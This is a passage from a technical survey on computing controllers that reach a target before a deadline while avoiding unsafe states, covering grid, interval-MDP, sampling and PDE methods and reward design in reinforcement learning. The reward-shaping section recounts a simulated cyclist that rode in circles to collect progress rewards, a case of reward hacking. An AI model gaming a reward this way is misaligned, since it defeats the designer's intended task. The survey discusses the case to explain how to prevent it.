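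These results concern exact answers, but an engineer can usually accept a small error. Since $V_n(s) \le V_N(s) \le V_\infty(s)$ for every $n$ up to $N$, an upper bound on $V_\infty(s)$ from the method of Quatmann and Katoen also bounds $V_N(s)$. Once this bound is within 0.001 of $V_n(s)$, the program can stop. A controller that follows the $n$-step policy and ignores the time left after that has a success probability within 0.001 of the best possible. In the cautious/gamble example, $V_{20}$ is above 0.999, so 20 steps of the recursion are enough for any longer deadline. A system as slow as the drone waiting for its one-in-ten-million lull would need tens of millions of steps.

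## Continuous states and continuous time with a known model

A real drone's position, speed and wind can take any value within a range, so a program cannot go through the states one by one. The recursion keeps its form, with an integral in place of the sum. For every state $s$ outside $G$ and $B$,

$$V_n(s) = \sup_a \int V_{n-1}(s')\, P(ds' \mid s, a).$$

A best policy still exists under mild conditions. Kariotoglou and colleagues prove that at every state some action attains the supremum if the set of actions is closed and bounded and the distribution of the next state depends continuously on the action. If this distribution also depends continuously on the state, then $V_n$ is continuous outside $G$ and $B$.

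Computing $V_n$ is harder. Suppose a drone flies along a line towards a pad, and at each step its position changes by its control input plus a Gaussian gust. With one step left, the value is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls in an interval, which any statistics library can compute. With two steps left, the program must integrate this value, as a function of position, against another Gaussian density and maximise over the inputs for every starting position. The result, $V_2$, has no simple formula, and $V_3$ depends on it. Haesaert and colleagues note that even the update at a single state seldom has an exact solution. A program must therefore represent each $V_n$ with finitely many numbers, and the methods below differ in how they choose these numbers and in how well their error can be bounded.

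Without a deadline, no algorithm can solve the problem for all such systems. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) explain in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* that the digits of one real number can encode the whole tape of a Turing machine, so an algorithm for exact reachability would also solve the halting problem. A deadline limits how long an approximation error can build up, but bounding the error still requires some assumption about how smoothly the system behaves.

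### Dividing the state space into cells

The most direct method, gridding, divides the space outside $G$ and $B$ into small cells, picks a centre $r$ in each, and runs the finite recursion on the centres. The approximation $\hat V_n$ is constant on each cell. The recursion uses the probability of moving from each centre into each cell under each action. For rectangular cells and independent Gaussian noise in each direction, this probability is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities.

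To bound the error, assume that moving the starting state by a distance $d$ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $Ld$, for a known constant $L$. The average of any function with values between 0 and 1 then also changes by at most $Ld$. Let $h$ be the largest distance from a centre to a point of its cell, and let $e_n$ be the largest error of $\hat V_n$ anywhere. For a state $s$ in the cell with centre $r$,

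$$|\hat V_n(s) - V_n(s)| \;\le\; |\hat V_n(r) - V_n(r)| + |V_n(r) - V_n(s)| \;\le\; e_{n-1} + Lh.$$

The first term is at most $e_{n-1}$ because $\hat V_n(r)$ and $V_n(r)$ average $\hat V_{n-1}$ and $V_{n-1}$ with the same probabilities, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge the difference. The second term is at most $Lh$ by the assumption. If the cells follow the edges of $G$ and $B$ exactly, then $e_0 = 0$, and so

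$$e_N \le N L h.$$

If the drone always takes the action that is best at the centre of its current cell, then by the same argument its true success probability is within $NLh$ of $\hat V_N$. It is therefore within $2NLh$ of the best possible.

This guarantee can require a very large number of grid cells. Suppose the drone moves in a square of 100 by 100 metres, and gusts have a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction. Then $L$ is about 0.4 per metre. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 after 40 steps, $h$ must be about 3 millimetres, which requires about 500 million cells. The true error of a much coarser grid may be acceptable, but this bound doesn't prove it.

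The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million, and six, enough for the position and velocity of a point in three-dimensional space, give a trillion. Halving $h$ in six dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 64. Hoshino and Nakahira put the practical limit of such methods at four or five state dimensions, unless the system has a special structure.

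The bound also fails if part of the state moves without noise. If the wind acts only on the drone's velocity, the drone's next position is an exact function of its current state. Even a tiny shift in the starting position then shifts the next position, so the probability of some set of next states drops from 1 to 0, and no finite $L$ satisfies the assumption. If a finite $L$ exists but is unknown, the answer still converges as the grid is refined, as Grover and colleagues point out for methods of this type, but the user cannot tell how accurate the current answer is.

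### Intervals in place of single probabilities

The bound $NLh$ adds the same worst-case error at every step, even in regions where the value hardly changes. An interval MDP instead puts the uncertainty into the transitions. Its states are the cells $z$, and each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses these models for nonlinear systems. Let $\Gamma(z,a)$ be the set of all distributions over next cells that respect the bounds. The recursion becomes

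$$\underline V_n(z) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \Gamma(z,a)} \; \sum_{z'} p(z')\, \underline V_{n-1}(z').$$

As in the games against an adversary, the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the least favourable distribution. The opponent's choice is easy to compute. The program gives each next cell its lower probability bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the cells in order of increasing value, filling each up to its upper bound. If the true distribution from every point of $z$ lies in $\Gamma(z,a)$, then $\underline V_N$ is a lower bound on the success probability of the resulting controller in the real system. This guarantee also requires the modeller to count a cell as part of $G$ only if it lies entirely inside $G$, and as part of $B$ if it touches $B$ at all.

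Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe a way to obtain the bounds for nonlinear systems with noise of any distribution. The program divides the possible noise values into pieces $c$ with probabilities $P(c)$. For each cell, action and piece, it computes the set $R_c$ of all states that the system can reach in one step. Then

$$\underline P(z' \mid z, a) = \sum_{c:\, R_c \subseteq z'} P(c), \qquad \overline P(z' \mid z, a) = \sum_{c:\, R_c \cap z' \ne \emptyset} P(c).$$

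The lower bound counts the noise pieces that certainly lead into $z'$, and the upper bound counts those that may do so. If the exact set $R_c$ is hard to compute, a larger set is safe to use but gives wider intervals.

Their example shows how loose these intervals can be. The system has six cells and five noise pieces, each with probability 1/5. For transitions from the first cell, no set $R_c$ fits inside a single cell, so every lower bound is 0. The intervals then allow the distribution (1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0), even though the fifth noise piece always leads into cell 5 or cell 6. If only those two cells belonged to $G$, the interval MDP would give a lower bound of 0 on the probability of success in one step, although the true probability is at least 1/5.

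Gracia and Lahijanian propose two remedies. The first adds bounds for groups of cells, here the condition that cells 5 and 6 together receive at least 1/5. The opponent's choice then becomes a linear program. The second lets chance select the noise piece and lets the opponent choose only among the cells that $R_c$ touches:

$$\underline V_n(z) = \max_a \sum_c P(c) \min_{z' :\, R_c \cap z' \ne \emptyset} \underline V_{n-1}(z').$$

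This version needs no linear program, and Gracia and Lahijanian prove that its bounds are at least as tight as those of the first remedy for any choice of groups. They state their results for reach-avoid problems without a deadline, but stopping the recursion after $N$ steps also handles a deadline. The number of cells still grows with the dimension, and Gracia and Lahijanian name this growth in the number of states as a weakness of existing abstraction methods.

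Samples can supply the intervals when the noise distribution is unknown. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses samples this way to compute lower bounds for a finite horizon. On a car-parking problem, with 10,000 samples, it reports better guarantees than an earlier sampling method. Smaller backward reachable sets (the sets from which the controller can steer the system into a given region) generally led to lower success probabilities in its experiments, probably because the car then needed more steps to reach its goal and the deadline limited how many it could take. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds intervals from sampled trajectories, but for nonlinear systems it still needs a continuity assumption, namely a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

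### Fitting a function to samples

Fitted value iteration estimates the value at a limited number of sampled states and fits a function, such as a small neural network, to the estimates, so it needs no cells. Haesaert and colleagues adapt this method to the reach-avoid problem. The method requires a finite set of actions and a simulator that can draw next states from any chosen state.

The algorithm works with the function $W_n$ from the previous section, starting from $\hat W_0 = 0$. For $n = 1, \dots, N-1$ it does the following:

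1. Draw $J$ states $s_1, \dots, s_J$ from a chosen density $\eta$ on the region outside $G$ and $B$.
2. For each $s_i$ and each action $a$, simulate $M$ next states $s'_{i,a,1}, \dots, s'_{i,a,M}$.
3. Estimate the value at each $s_i$ by
$$y_i = \max_a \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^M \Big[ 1_G(s'_{i,a,j}) + 1_{(G \cup B)^c}(s'_{i,a,j})\, \hat W_{n-1}(s'_{i,a,j}) \Big].$$
4. Let $\hat W_n$ be the function $w$ in the chosen class that minimises $\sum_i |w(s_i) - y_i|^q$, where $q \ge 1$ is fixed.

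At the last step, only the value at the starting state $s_0$ is needed, so the algorithm estimates it from fresh simulations without fitting a function.

Each fit has two kinds of error. Sampling error shrinks as $J$ and $M$ grow. The other kind comes from the function class, which may contain no good approximation to the updated value, and more samples do not reduce it. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the combined error of the $n$th fit, measured as an average weighted by $\eta$, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error of the final estimate at $s_0$. The error of the reported success probability is then at most

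$$\beta_0 \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \beta^{(N-1-n)/q}\, \varepsilon_n + \varepsilon_N.$$

Since the program's only information about the $\varepsilon_n$ comes from samples, the resulting bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, whereas the bound for gridding holds with certainty.

The factor $\beta$ arises because the fit controls only the average error. A transition may take the system from many states into a small region where the fit is poor, so that errors there count for more at the next step. Writing $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the density of the next state, and letting $s$ and $s'$ range over the states outside both sets,

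$$\beta = \sup_{s'} \int \frac{\max_a p(s' \mid s, a)\, \eta(s)}{\eta(s')} \, ds.$$

The factor $\beta_0$ is the corresponding comparison for the first transition from $s_0$. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with the deadline, and the fits closest to the deadline contribute most to it. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the errors from those fits shrink as they propagate back to $s_0$.

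In the case study of Haesaert and colleagues, two connected rooms each have a heater that can be on or off. Both temperatures must enter the range from 19.25 to 20.25 degrees within 10 steps without leaving the range from 17.5 to 22. The method uses 600 sampled states per step, 1,000 simulated next states for each state and action, and a network of 50 Gaussian functions. When both rooms start at 19 degrees, it switches both heaters on and estimates a success probability of 0.88. The estimate falls to 0.52 when both start at 18 degrees. With one step left, the policy is inaccurate far from the target range, because the value is nearly flat there and the samples give little information about which action is better.

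The individual fits have small estimated errors, between 0.003 and 0.005. However, $\beta$ is 3.07, and the bound that Haesaert and colleagues compute from samples uses $q = 1$, so it multiplies the error of the first fit by $3.07^8$, or about 7,900. This term alone adds at least 24 to a bound on the error of a probability, so the guarantee is useless at 10 steps even though the fits may be accurate. Haesaert and colleagues report the exponential growth and recommend a density $\eta$ that follows the system's movements more closely. They also point out that simulating the finished policy directly estimates its success probability. With 10,000 independent runs, this estimate is within 0.017 of the true probability with 99% confidence for any $\beta$, but it does not show how much better another policy could do.

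The sample sizes in their general bound do not depend directly on the number of state variables, whereas the number of grid cells does. The number of state variables can still affect the sample sizes indirectly, since a function of many variables may need a larger function class to represent it.

### A linear program with infinitely many constraints

The linear program for finite models also has a continuous version. Given $V_{n-1}$, Kariotoglou and colleagues look for the function $V$ that solves

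$$\min_V \int V(s)\, \nu(ds) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge \int V_{n-1}(s')\, P(ds' \mid s,a)$$

for all $s$ outside $G$ and $B$ and all actions $a$, where $\nu$ is a weighting over the states. As in the finite case, $V_n$ is the minimum, and every function that satisfies the constraints is an upper bound on it. Any other minimiser differs from $V_n$ only on a set to which $\nu$ gives weight zero.

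This program has infinitely many unknowns, one for each state, and infinitely many constraints. To reduce the unknowns, Kariotoglou and colleagues write $V$ as a weighted sum $\sum_{i=1}^m w_i \varphi_i$ of $m$ Gaussian bumps with fixed centres and widths, which leaves only the weights $w_i$ to find. If the noise is Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, and the sets are unions of boxes, the integrals have a closed form because the product of two Gaussians is a Gaussian up to a constant. At this stage, the solution is still a guaranteed upper bound on $V_n$. The choice of $\nu$ now matters because it determines where the weighted sum fits $V_n$ most closely.

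To reduce the constraints, they impose them only at randomly drawn pairs of states and actions. With

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

drawn pairs, the solution violates the constraint on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs, with confidence $1-\delta$. For 100 bumps, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 4,184 constraints. The solution is then no longer certain to be an upper bound everywhere.

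Even a guaranteed upper bound does not show how likely the controller derived from it is to succeed, so Kariotoglou and colleagues also simulated the controller. In their first test, which has one control input for each state variable, a point in a box must reach a small box at the centre within five steps. They sampled 100 starting states and ran 100 simulations from each.

| State variables | Inputs | Bumps | Constraints | Mean gap between predicted and simulated success | Time per step |
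|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 4,184 | 0.069 | 6 s |
| 3 | 3 | 500 | 20,184 | 0.104 | 135 s |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 40,184 | 0.224 | 970 s |

Kariotoglou and colleagues describe their work as the first to treat stochastic reach-avoid problems with up to eight continuous dimensions. That number includes the inputs, so the largest system in the table has four state variables. The predictions for that system are off by 0.22 on average. With three state variables and 500 bumps, raising the number of constraints from 400 to 40,000 reduced the average difference in success rate between their controller and a well-tuned standard controller from 0.283 to 0.036.

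In a more demanding test, with six state variables and two inputs, a 1:43 scale model racing car had to take a tight corner with an obstacle within six steps of 0.08 seconds each. With 2,000 bumps, the program predicted success probabilities of 0.98 for a slow entry and 1 for a fast one, and the success rates in 100 simulations of each were 1 and 0.99. The controller steered the car past the obstacle on opposite sides at the two speeds, because the car may slip if it turns sharply while moving fast. On the real track, the team applied controls computed in advance; solving the optimisation during the drive would have required a special solver. They report that the car still got through the corner.

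### Continuous time

So far, the system has moved in steps, and nothing between two steps counted. In continuous time, a drone that cuts across a corner of closed airspace fails at the moment it enters. The usual model is a diffusion,

$$dX_t = f(X_t, u_t)\, dt + \sigma(X_t, u_t)\, dZ_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control, $f$ the average direction of movement, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, and $Z_t$ a Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of many small independent shocks. Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2012), in *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions*, reduce the problem to one of stopping. A run ends when it first enters $G$ or $B$, or when the deadline $T$ arrives, and it earns 1 if it is in $G$ at that moment and 0 otherwise. If $G$ and $B$ are closed and have no point in common, the highest expected payoff is the best reach-avoid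 probability.

Let $V(\tau, s)$ be this probability with time $\tau$ left. Over a short time $\Delta$, the recursion reads $V(\tau, s) \approx \sup_u E[V(\tau - \Delta, X_\Delta)]$. Expanding the right-hand side gives

$$V(\tau,s) + \Delta \, \sup_u \Big[ -\partial_\tau V + f \cdot \nabla V + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^\top \nabla^2 V\big) \Big],$$

up to terms much smaller than $\Delta$. The second derivatives appear because the typical size of a Brownian movement over time $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so its square is of the same order as $\Delta$. Subtracting $V(\tau,s)$ and dividing by $\Delta$ leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

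$$\partial_\tau V = \sup_u \Big[ f \cdot \nabla V + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma\sigma^\top \nabla^2 V\big) \Big] \quad \text{outside } G \text{ and } B,$$

with $V = 1$ on the boundary of $G$ and $V = 0$ on the boundary of $B$. With no time left, $V = 0$ everywhere outside $G$.

These conditions conflict at the edge of $G$ as the deadline arrives, because the value must be 1 on the edge and 0 immediately outside it. For example, a particle with no control, no avoid set and noise of strength 1 that starts at distance $x$ from the target reaches it in time with probability $2\Phi(-x/\sqrt{\tau})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. As $x$ and $\tau$ shrink to zero, this probability stays at 0.32 if $x = \sqrt{\tau}$ and at 0.92 if $x = 0.1\sqrt{\tau}$, so the value has no single limit there. Its slope at the edge, about $0.8/\sqrt{\tau}$ in size, grows without limit.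 The same conflict would occur at all times wherever $G$ and $B$ touched, but they cannot touch because they are required to be closed and separate.

The equation therefore has no classical solution, meaning one that has all the derivatives in the equation and matches the boundary values continuously. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead use a weaker notion, the viscosity solution. It is defined by comparing $V$ with smooth functions that touch it from above or below, so $V$ need not be differentiable or even continuous. Hoshino and Nakahira's statement of the result requires a bounded domain, smooth boundaries, and noise that acts in every direction.

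Standard equation solvers expect a continuous solution. To provide one, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues shrink the target to the set $G_\epsilon$ of points that lie at least $\epsilon$ inside $G$. A run now ends on entering $G_\epsilon$ instead of $G$, and the payoff is

$$\ell_\epsilon(s) = \max\Big\{ 1 - \frac{\mathrm{dist}(s, G_\epsilon)}{\epsilon},\; 0 \Big\}.$$

This payoff is 1 on $G_\epsilon$ and falls steadily to 0 across a strip of width $\epsilon$. The values on the edge of $G_\epsilon$ and at the deadline now agree, because a drone that runs out of time just outside $G_\epsilon$ still receives almost 1. The value $V_\epsilon$ is continuous and approaches $V$ as $\epsilon$ goes to 0. It never overestimates $V$, because a run receives a payoff only if it has entered $G$ without first entering $B$. Hoshino and Nakahira replace the ramp with a smoother function to obtain a classical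 solution, which they need to train a neural network on the equation.

Smoothing does not reduce the number of dimensions. A small $\epsilon$ brings $V_\epsilon$ close to $V$ but requires a grid fine enough to resolve the narrow strip.

### Random waits between decisions

In some systems, the time between decisions is random. For example, a pilot may receive a new instruction at each waypoint, and the wind affects when the aircraft arrives. A semi-Markov decision process describes this with a kernel $Q(D, t \mid s, a)$, the probability that the next state is in the set $D$ and the wait is at most $t$. The deadline $T$ is in clock time, so the number of decisions before it varies from run to run.

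Li and Guo (2025), in *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, also let the avoid set change, so that $B_k$ is the avoid set at the $k$th decision. Their examples include flocks of birds, bad weather and roads closed after an accident. Making the avoid set absorbing no longer works, because a place that is dangerous at one decision may be safe at the next. They solve this by adding the number of decisions so far to the state. The pairs $(s,k)$ with $s$ in $B_k$ then form a single fixed avoid set. With time $t$ left, the best success probability satisfies

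$$V(s,k,t) = \max_a \int_{u \le t} V(s', k+1, t-u)\; Q(ds', du \mid s, a)$$

for $s$ outside $G$ and $B_k$. It is 1 if $s$ is in $G$ and 0 if $s$ is in $B_k$.

The system must not make infinitely many decisions before the deadline, as it would if its successive waits were a half, a quarter, an eighth of a minute and so on. Li and Guo rule this out by requiring that, for some positive numbers $\delta$ and $\epsilon_0$, every wait exceeds $\delta$ with probability at least $\epsilon_0$. This condition also bounds how many decisions a program must consider. Suppose each wait exceeds one minute with probability at least 1/2, and the deadline is 10 minutes away. Forty complete waits can fit into that time only if at most nine of them exceed a minute, and the probability of that is at most 0.00034. Ignoring everything after the 40th decision therefore changes the value by no more than 0.00034.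 Li and Guo's algorithm works backwards from a late decision, one decision per iteration, and returns a policy whose value is within any chosen distance of the best.

In this model, the avoid set depends on the number of decisions made so far rather than the time. This suits an obstacle tied to a stage of the route, but it only roughly represents a storm due at three o'clock, because the fifth decision may come at very different times in different runs.

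Other systems have several random timers running at once, for example when a repair must finish before a backup battery fails. The state must then include the time left on every timer. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) replaces these real numbers with intervals, which gives a finite MDP, though it can be large if many combinations of intervals are possible. Chance selects the interval for each timer, but the policy may then choose the exact value within it. A real controller can't make this choice, so the computed maximum probability of reaching a set is too high.

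For example, let the repair time be uniform between 2 and 4 hours and the battery life uniform between 1 and 3 hours. The repair finishes first with probability 1/8. With one interval per timer, the policy can choose 2 hours for the repair and 3 for the battery, so the upper bound on the probability of success is 1. With intervals one hour long, it can succeed only if both times fall between 2 and 3 hours, so the bound drops to 1/4. An upper bound like this can prove that a fault is unlikely under every policy, but guaranteeing success requires a lower bound, like the one from an interval MDP, where an opponent rather than the controller resolves the uncertainty.

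## Rewarding speed and rewarding punctuality

The methods so far compute a policy from a known model. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trying it out, aiming to maximise a total reward chosen by the designer. For a task with a deadline, designers often reward speed, for instance by deducting a point for every step before arrival. This works if the policy that arrives soonest on average is also the most likely to meet the deadline, which may not be true when arrival times are random.

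### Expected time and on-time probability

Suppose the drone can reach the pad by two routes, both well clear of closed airspace. Route A always takes 5 steps. Route B takes 2 steps with probability 0.9 and, because of a headwind, 20 steps with probability 0.1. Route B takes $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$ steps on average, so a controller that minimises expected time chooses B.

| Deadline in steps | On time by route A | On time by route B |
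|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 to 19 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20 or more | 1 | 1 |

With a deadline of 6, the drone should take A, which is always on time, but with a deadline of 3 it should take B. The expected time does not depend on the deadline, so minimising it leads to B in both cases.

Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give the example of an employee who can drive, cycle or take the train to work. Driving has the lowest mean time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train takes 37 minutes with probability 0.9. If it is late, waiting another 3 minutes is enough with probability 0.9, so the probability of arriving within 40 minutes is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. To minimize the expected time, a policy only needs to depend on the current state, and a program can find such a policy in polynomial time. To maximize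 the probability of meeting a deadline, the policy must also take into account how much time has passed, and the problem is PSPACE-hard.

Transport researchers call the second problem stochastic on-time arrival. *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks* (2018) motivates it with travellers who have a flight to catch and care more about being on time than about their average journey. Fan, Kalaba and Moore (2005), in *Arriving on Time*, derived a recursion for choosing the next junction. Let $p_{ij}$ be the density of the travel time from junction $i$ to junction $j$, and $u_i(t)$ the best probability of reaching the destination from $i$ with time $t$ left. Then

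$$u_i(t) = \max_j \int_0^t p_{ij}(\omega)\, u_j(t - \omega)\, d\omega,$$

with $u = 1$ at the destination. This is the recursion for $V_n$ with an empty avoid set and with random travel times in place of single steps.

Because the best choice depends on the time left, a fixed route is generally worse than a policy. Suppose the drone reaches a junction between routes A and B with either 6 or 3 steps left, each with probability 0.5. Route A always succeeds with 6 steps left and never with 3, while B succeeds with probability 0.9 in both cases. A policy that takes A with 6 steps left and B with 3 succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$. Always taking B succeeds with probability 0.9, and always taking A with probability 0.5. Niknami and Samaranayake (2014), in *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem*, point out that ordinary route planners rely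 on every part of a best route being a best route itself, which does not hold here. Their method finds the best fixed route by searching among partial routes, using the policy's success probability as an upper bound on each one's chance of success.

The best policy may even involve turning back. Suppose a driver has 8 minutes to reach a destination. A tunnel leads there in 2 minutes with probability 0.9 and in 9 minutes otherwise. A road to a bridge takes 1 minute with probability 0.9 and 5 minutes otherwise, and the drive from the bridge to the destination always takes 7 minutes. The driver should try the bridge first. If reaching it takes 1 minute, the driver will be on time. If it takes 5 minutes, the driver should return to the start, which takes 1 minute, and try the tunnel with the remaining 2. This plan succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, compared with 0.9 for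 taking the tunnel immediately.

Flajolet, Blandin and Jaillet (2014), in *Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty*, treat speed and punctuality as special cases of one problem. The traveller maximises $E[f(T - X)]$, where $T$ is the deadline, $X$ is the random travel time and $f$ is a function of the time to spare. If $f(t) = 1$ for $t \ge 0$ and $f(t) = 0$ for $t < 0$, the traveller maximises the probability of arriving on time. Setting $f(t) = t$ minimises expected travel time, and setting $f(t) = \min(t, 0)$ minimises expected lateness. If travel times on different roads are independent, and $f$ satisfies conditions that rule out driving in circles forever, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the location and the time left.

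For a few functions $f$, the best choice does not depend on the time left. With $f(t) = t$, changing the time left adds the same constant to the value of every choice, and with an exponential $f$ it multiplies every value by the same factor. The on-time probability lacks this property, so a policy that ignores the time left is usually not the best one.

The same distinction arises outside routing. McMillen (2006), in *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, considers robot soccer where the aim is to be ahead at full time by any margin. In each step, balanced play scores with probability 0.05 and concedes with probability 0.05. Offensive play scores with probability 0.25 and concedes with probability 0.5, while defensive play scores with probability 0.01 and concedes with probability 0.02. Balanced play has the highest expected goal difference per step, 0, so a team maximising expected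 goal difference always uses it. But with one step left, a team that is one goal down is five times as likely to equalise with offensive play, and a team that is one goal up should defend. McMillen computes the best policy by adding the steps left and the current score to the state, and rewarding only the final result.

### A discount as a random deadline

Many learning algorithms multiply a reward received after $k$ steps by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If the only reward is 1 for entering $G$, and a run ends when it enters $G$ or $B$, discounting favours early arrival.

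Imagine that before every step the run stops with probability $1 - \gamma$, independently of everything else, and let $D$ be the number of steps it completes. The run completes at least $k$ steps with probability $\gamma^k$, so

$$E\big[\gamma^{T_G}\, 1\{T_G < T_B\}\big] = P\big(T_G \le D \ \text{ and } \ T_G < T_B\big).$$

The expected discounted reward is therefore the reach-avoid probability for a random deadline $D$ with a geometric distribution. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) uses the well-known general version of this fact to turn any discounted MDP into an undiscounted one that stops with probability $1 - \gamma$ at every step.

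The mean of $D$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected number of steps left is the same however long the drone has been flying, whereas a real deadline gets closer. The best policy therefore doesn't need to take elapsed time into account.

In the earlier example of the hovering drone, the cautious action reaches the pad with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing, while the gamble reaches it with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in closed airspace. Always being cautious has a discounted value $v$ that satisfies $v = 0.3\gamma + 0.7\gamma v$, so $v = 0.3\gamma/(1 - 0.7\gamma)$. The gamble has value $0.6\gamma$. Always being cautious therefore has the higher discounted value when $1 - 0.7\gamma < 0.5$, that is, when $\gamma > 5/7 \approx 0.714$, and the gamble has the higher value when $\gamma$ is below this threshold. No choice of $\gamma$ produces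 the best policy for a deadline of two or more steps, which is to be cautious until the last step and then gamble.

Route B has a higher discounted value than route A for every discount factor. Because $\gamma^x$ is convex in $x$, the discounted value of B is at least $\gamma^{3.8}$, which exceeds A's value of $\gamma^5$. A designer with a deadline of 6 might choose $\gamma = 6/7$ to give the random deadline a mean of 6. The discounted values are then 0.46 for A and 0.67 for B, although the true on-time probabilities are 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Discounting is one of the exponential cases that Flajolet and colleagues describe, so the selected policy ignores the time left.

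Adding the remaining time to the state reliably helps only if the designer also removes the discount. Suppose the run ends at step 6 and the reward is still $\gamma^{T_G}$. Route A then has value $\gamma^5$ and route B has value $0.9\gamma^2$, so the controller takes A only if $\gamma$ is above 0.965. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the right answer here, but 0.95 does not. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the problem, and the total reward stays finite because the number of steps is limited.

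### Fastest policies and deadline-safe policies

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium, 2024) that reward designers overlook the difference between finishing as soon as possible and finishing by the deadline. They call a policy "deadline-safe" if, from every starting state, it reaches the target within $N$ steps and stays out of the unsafe set until step $N$. They call it an "as soon as possible" (ASAP) policy if no other safe policy reaches the target earlier.

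They prove that these classes can differ. If the target is one step away and the deadline is two steps away, a policy that waits one step before moving is deadline-safe but not ASAP. They also prove that every ASAP policy is deadline-safe, provided some deadline-safe policy exists. No policy can arrive earlier than an ASAP policy, so if an ASAP policy missed the deadline, every other policy would miss it too.

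The second proof assumes that each policy has a single arrival time from each starting state, which is true in their definitions, where the next state is a fixed function $f(s, a)$ of the current state and action. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) likewise notes that the on-time problem reduces to the ordinary shortest-path problem when travel times are deterministic.

With random arrival times, the statement fails if "soonest" means the lowest expected time. Route B is then the ASAP choice, but it misses a deadline of 6 with probability 0.1, while route A always meets it. The statement holds if an ASAP policy must instead have the highest probability of arriving by every possible deadline, but such a policy often does not exist. In the cautious/gamble example, the best policy for a one-step deadline gambles at once, but the best policy for a two-step deadline does not.

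This limits the argument of Liu and colleagues in both random and deterministic systems. They aim to maximise the probability of success in an MDP with random transitions, where speed and punctuality conflict, but their subset result does not apply there. In a deterministic system the result applies, and it implies that an exact solver looking for the fastest policy would meet the deadline whenever this is possible. A special reward for punctuality can then help only by making learning easier.

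### Rewarding progress

Learning from a reward that comes only on arrival is hard because an untrained controller may never reach the target. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, for example for getting closer to the target. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known failure from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting this reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. Earning a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

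In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who returns to the starting point has then gained nothing, since the rewards for approaching the goal and the penalties for moving away cancel. More generally, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the rewards along a run of $N$ steps add up to $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, because all the terms in between cancel. The starting state does not depend on the policy. In a discounted problem without a deadline, the first term vanishes as $N$ grows, and every policy gains the same constant.

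Liu and colleagues consider a reward of this kind for the deadline problem. The controller receives 10 if it is at the target at step $N$, and $d(s_{t-1}) - d(s_t)$ at every other step, where $d(s)$ is the distance to the target. They reject this reward, arguing that it gives faster policies a higher total and so encourages reward hacking.

Without a discount, their objection is almost entirely wrong, because the distance differences add up to the distance covered, no matter when the controller covers it. In their example of a chain, the target is three moves away and the deadline is 5. The controller may move or wait at each step, and it cannot leave the target. If it arrives at step 3 or step 4, it earns 3 for the distance and 10 at the deadline, for a total of 13. Only arrival at step 5 earns less, 12, because the final reward replaces the last distance difference. Giving both rewards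 at that step would raise this total to 13 as well. With a discount below 1, their objection is correct, since earlier progress then counts for more, but their analysis of deadlines sets $\gamma = 1$.

The real difficulty lies in the runs that fail. Their progress rewards add up to $d(s_0) - d(s_N)$, so a run that ends close to the target earns more than one that ends far away, although both have failed. Suppose the drone starts 10 cells from the pad and receives 1 for arriving and 0.1 for each cell of progress. Policy X is on time with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends where it started. Policy Y is on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends one cell short. Their expected totals are

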